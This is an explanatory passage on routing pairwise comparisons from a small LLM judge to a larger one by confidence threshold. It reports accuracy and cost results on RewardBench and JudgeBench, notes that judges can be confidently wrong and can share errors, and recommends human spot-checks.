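The researchers tested the procedure on 570 new pairs, where Jev scored 76.1% alone and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. The combined system also scored 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. On easier RewardBench pairs, with a threshold chosen by the simpler rule, it sent 25% to GPT-6 and saved about three quarters of the cost.

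Judges that people can run themselves did less well as the first stage. With Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B model that gives each answer a numerical score, the combined system scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-6 on RewardBench but 6.7 points lower on JudgeBench. The researchers set its threshold on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, which shows why each task needs its own threshold. Qwen3-32B avoided large losses, but mainly because it decided only 4% of the JudgeBench pairs itself.

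Escalation fails when the judge is confident and wrong. On 200 general answers without a reference, Jev and two GPT models agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was above 90%. Jev's confidence didn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have helped. A threshold that works for pairs may also be unsafe when the judge chooses among more answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grows, higher confidence no longer reliably means a lower risk of disagreeing with people.

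A stronger judge also can't fix a mistake it shares with the weaker one. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 made 15 of the same 75 errors that Jev made. You can only find out how common such shared errors are in your own work by having a person check a random sample of the final verdicts, including those the small judge was sure about.
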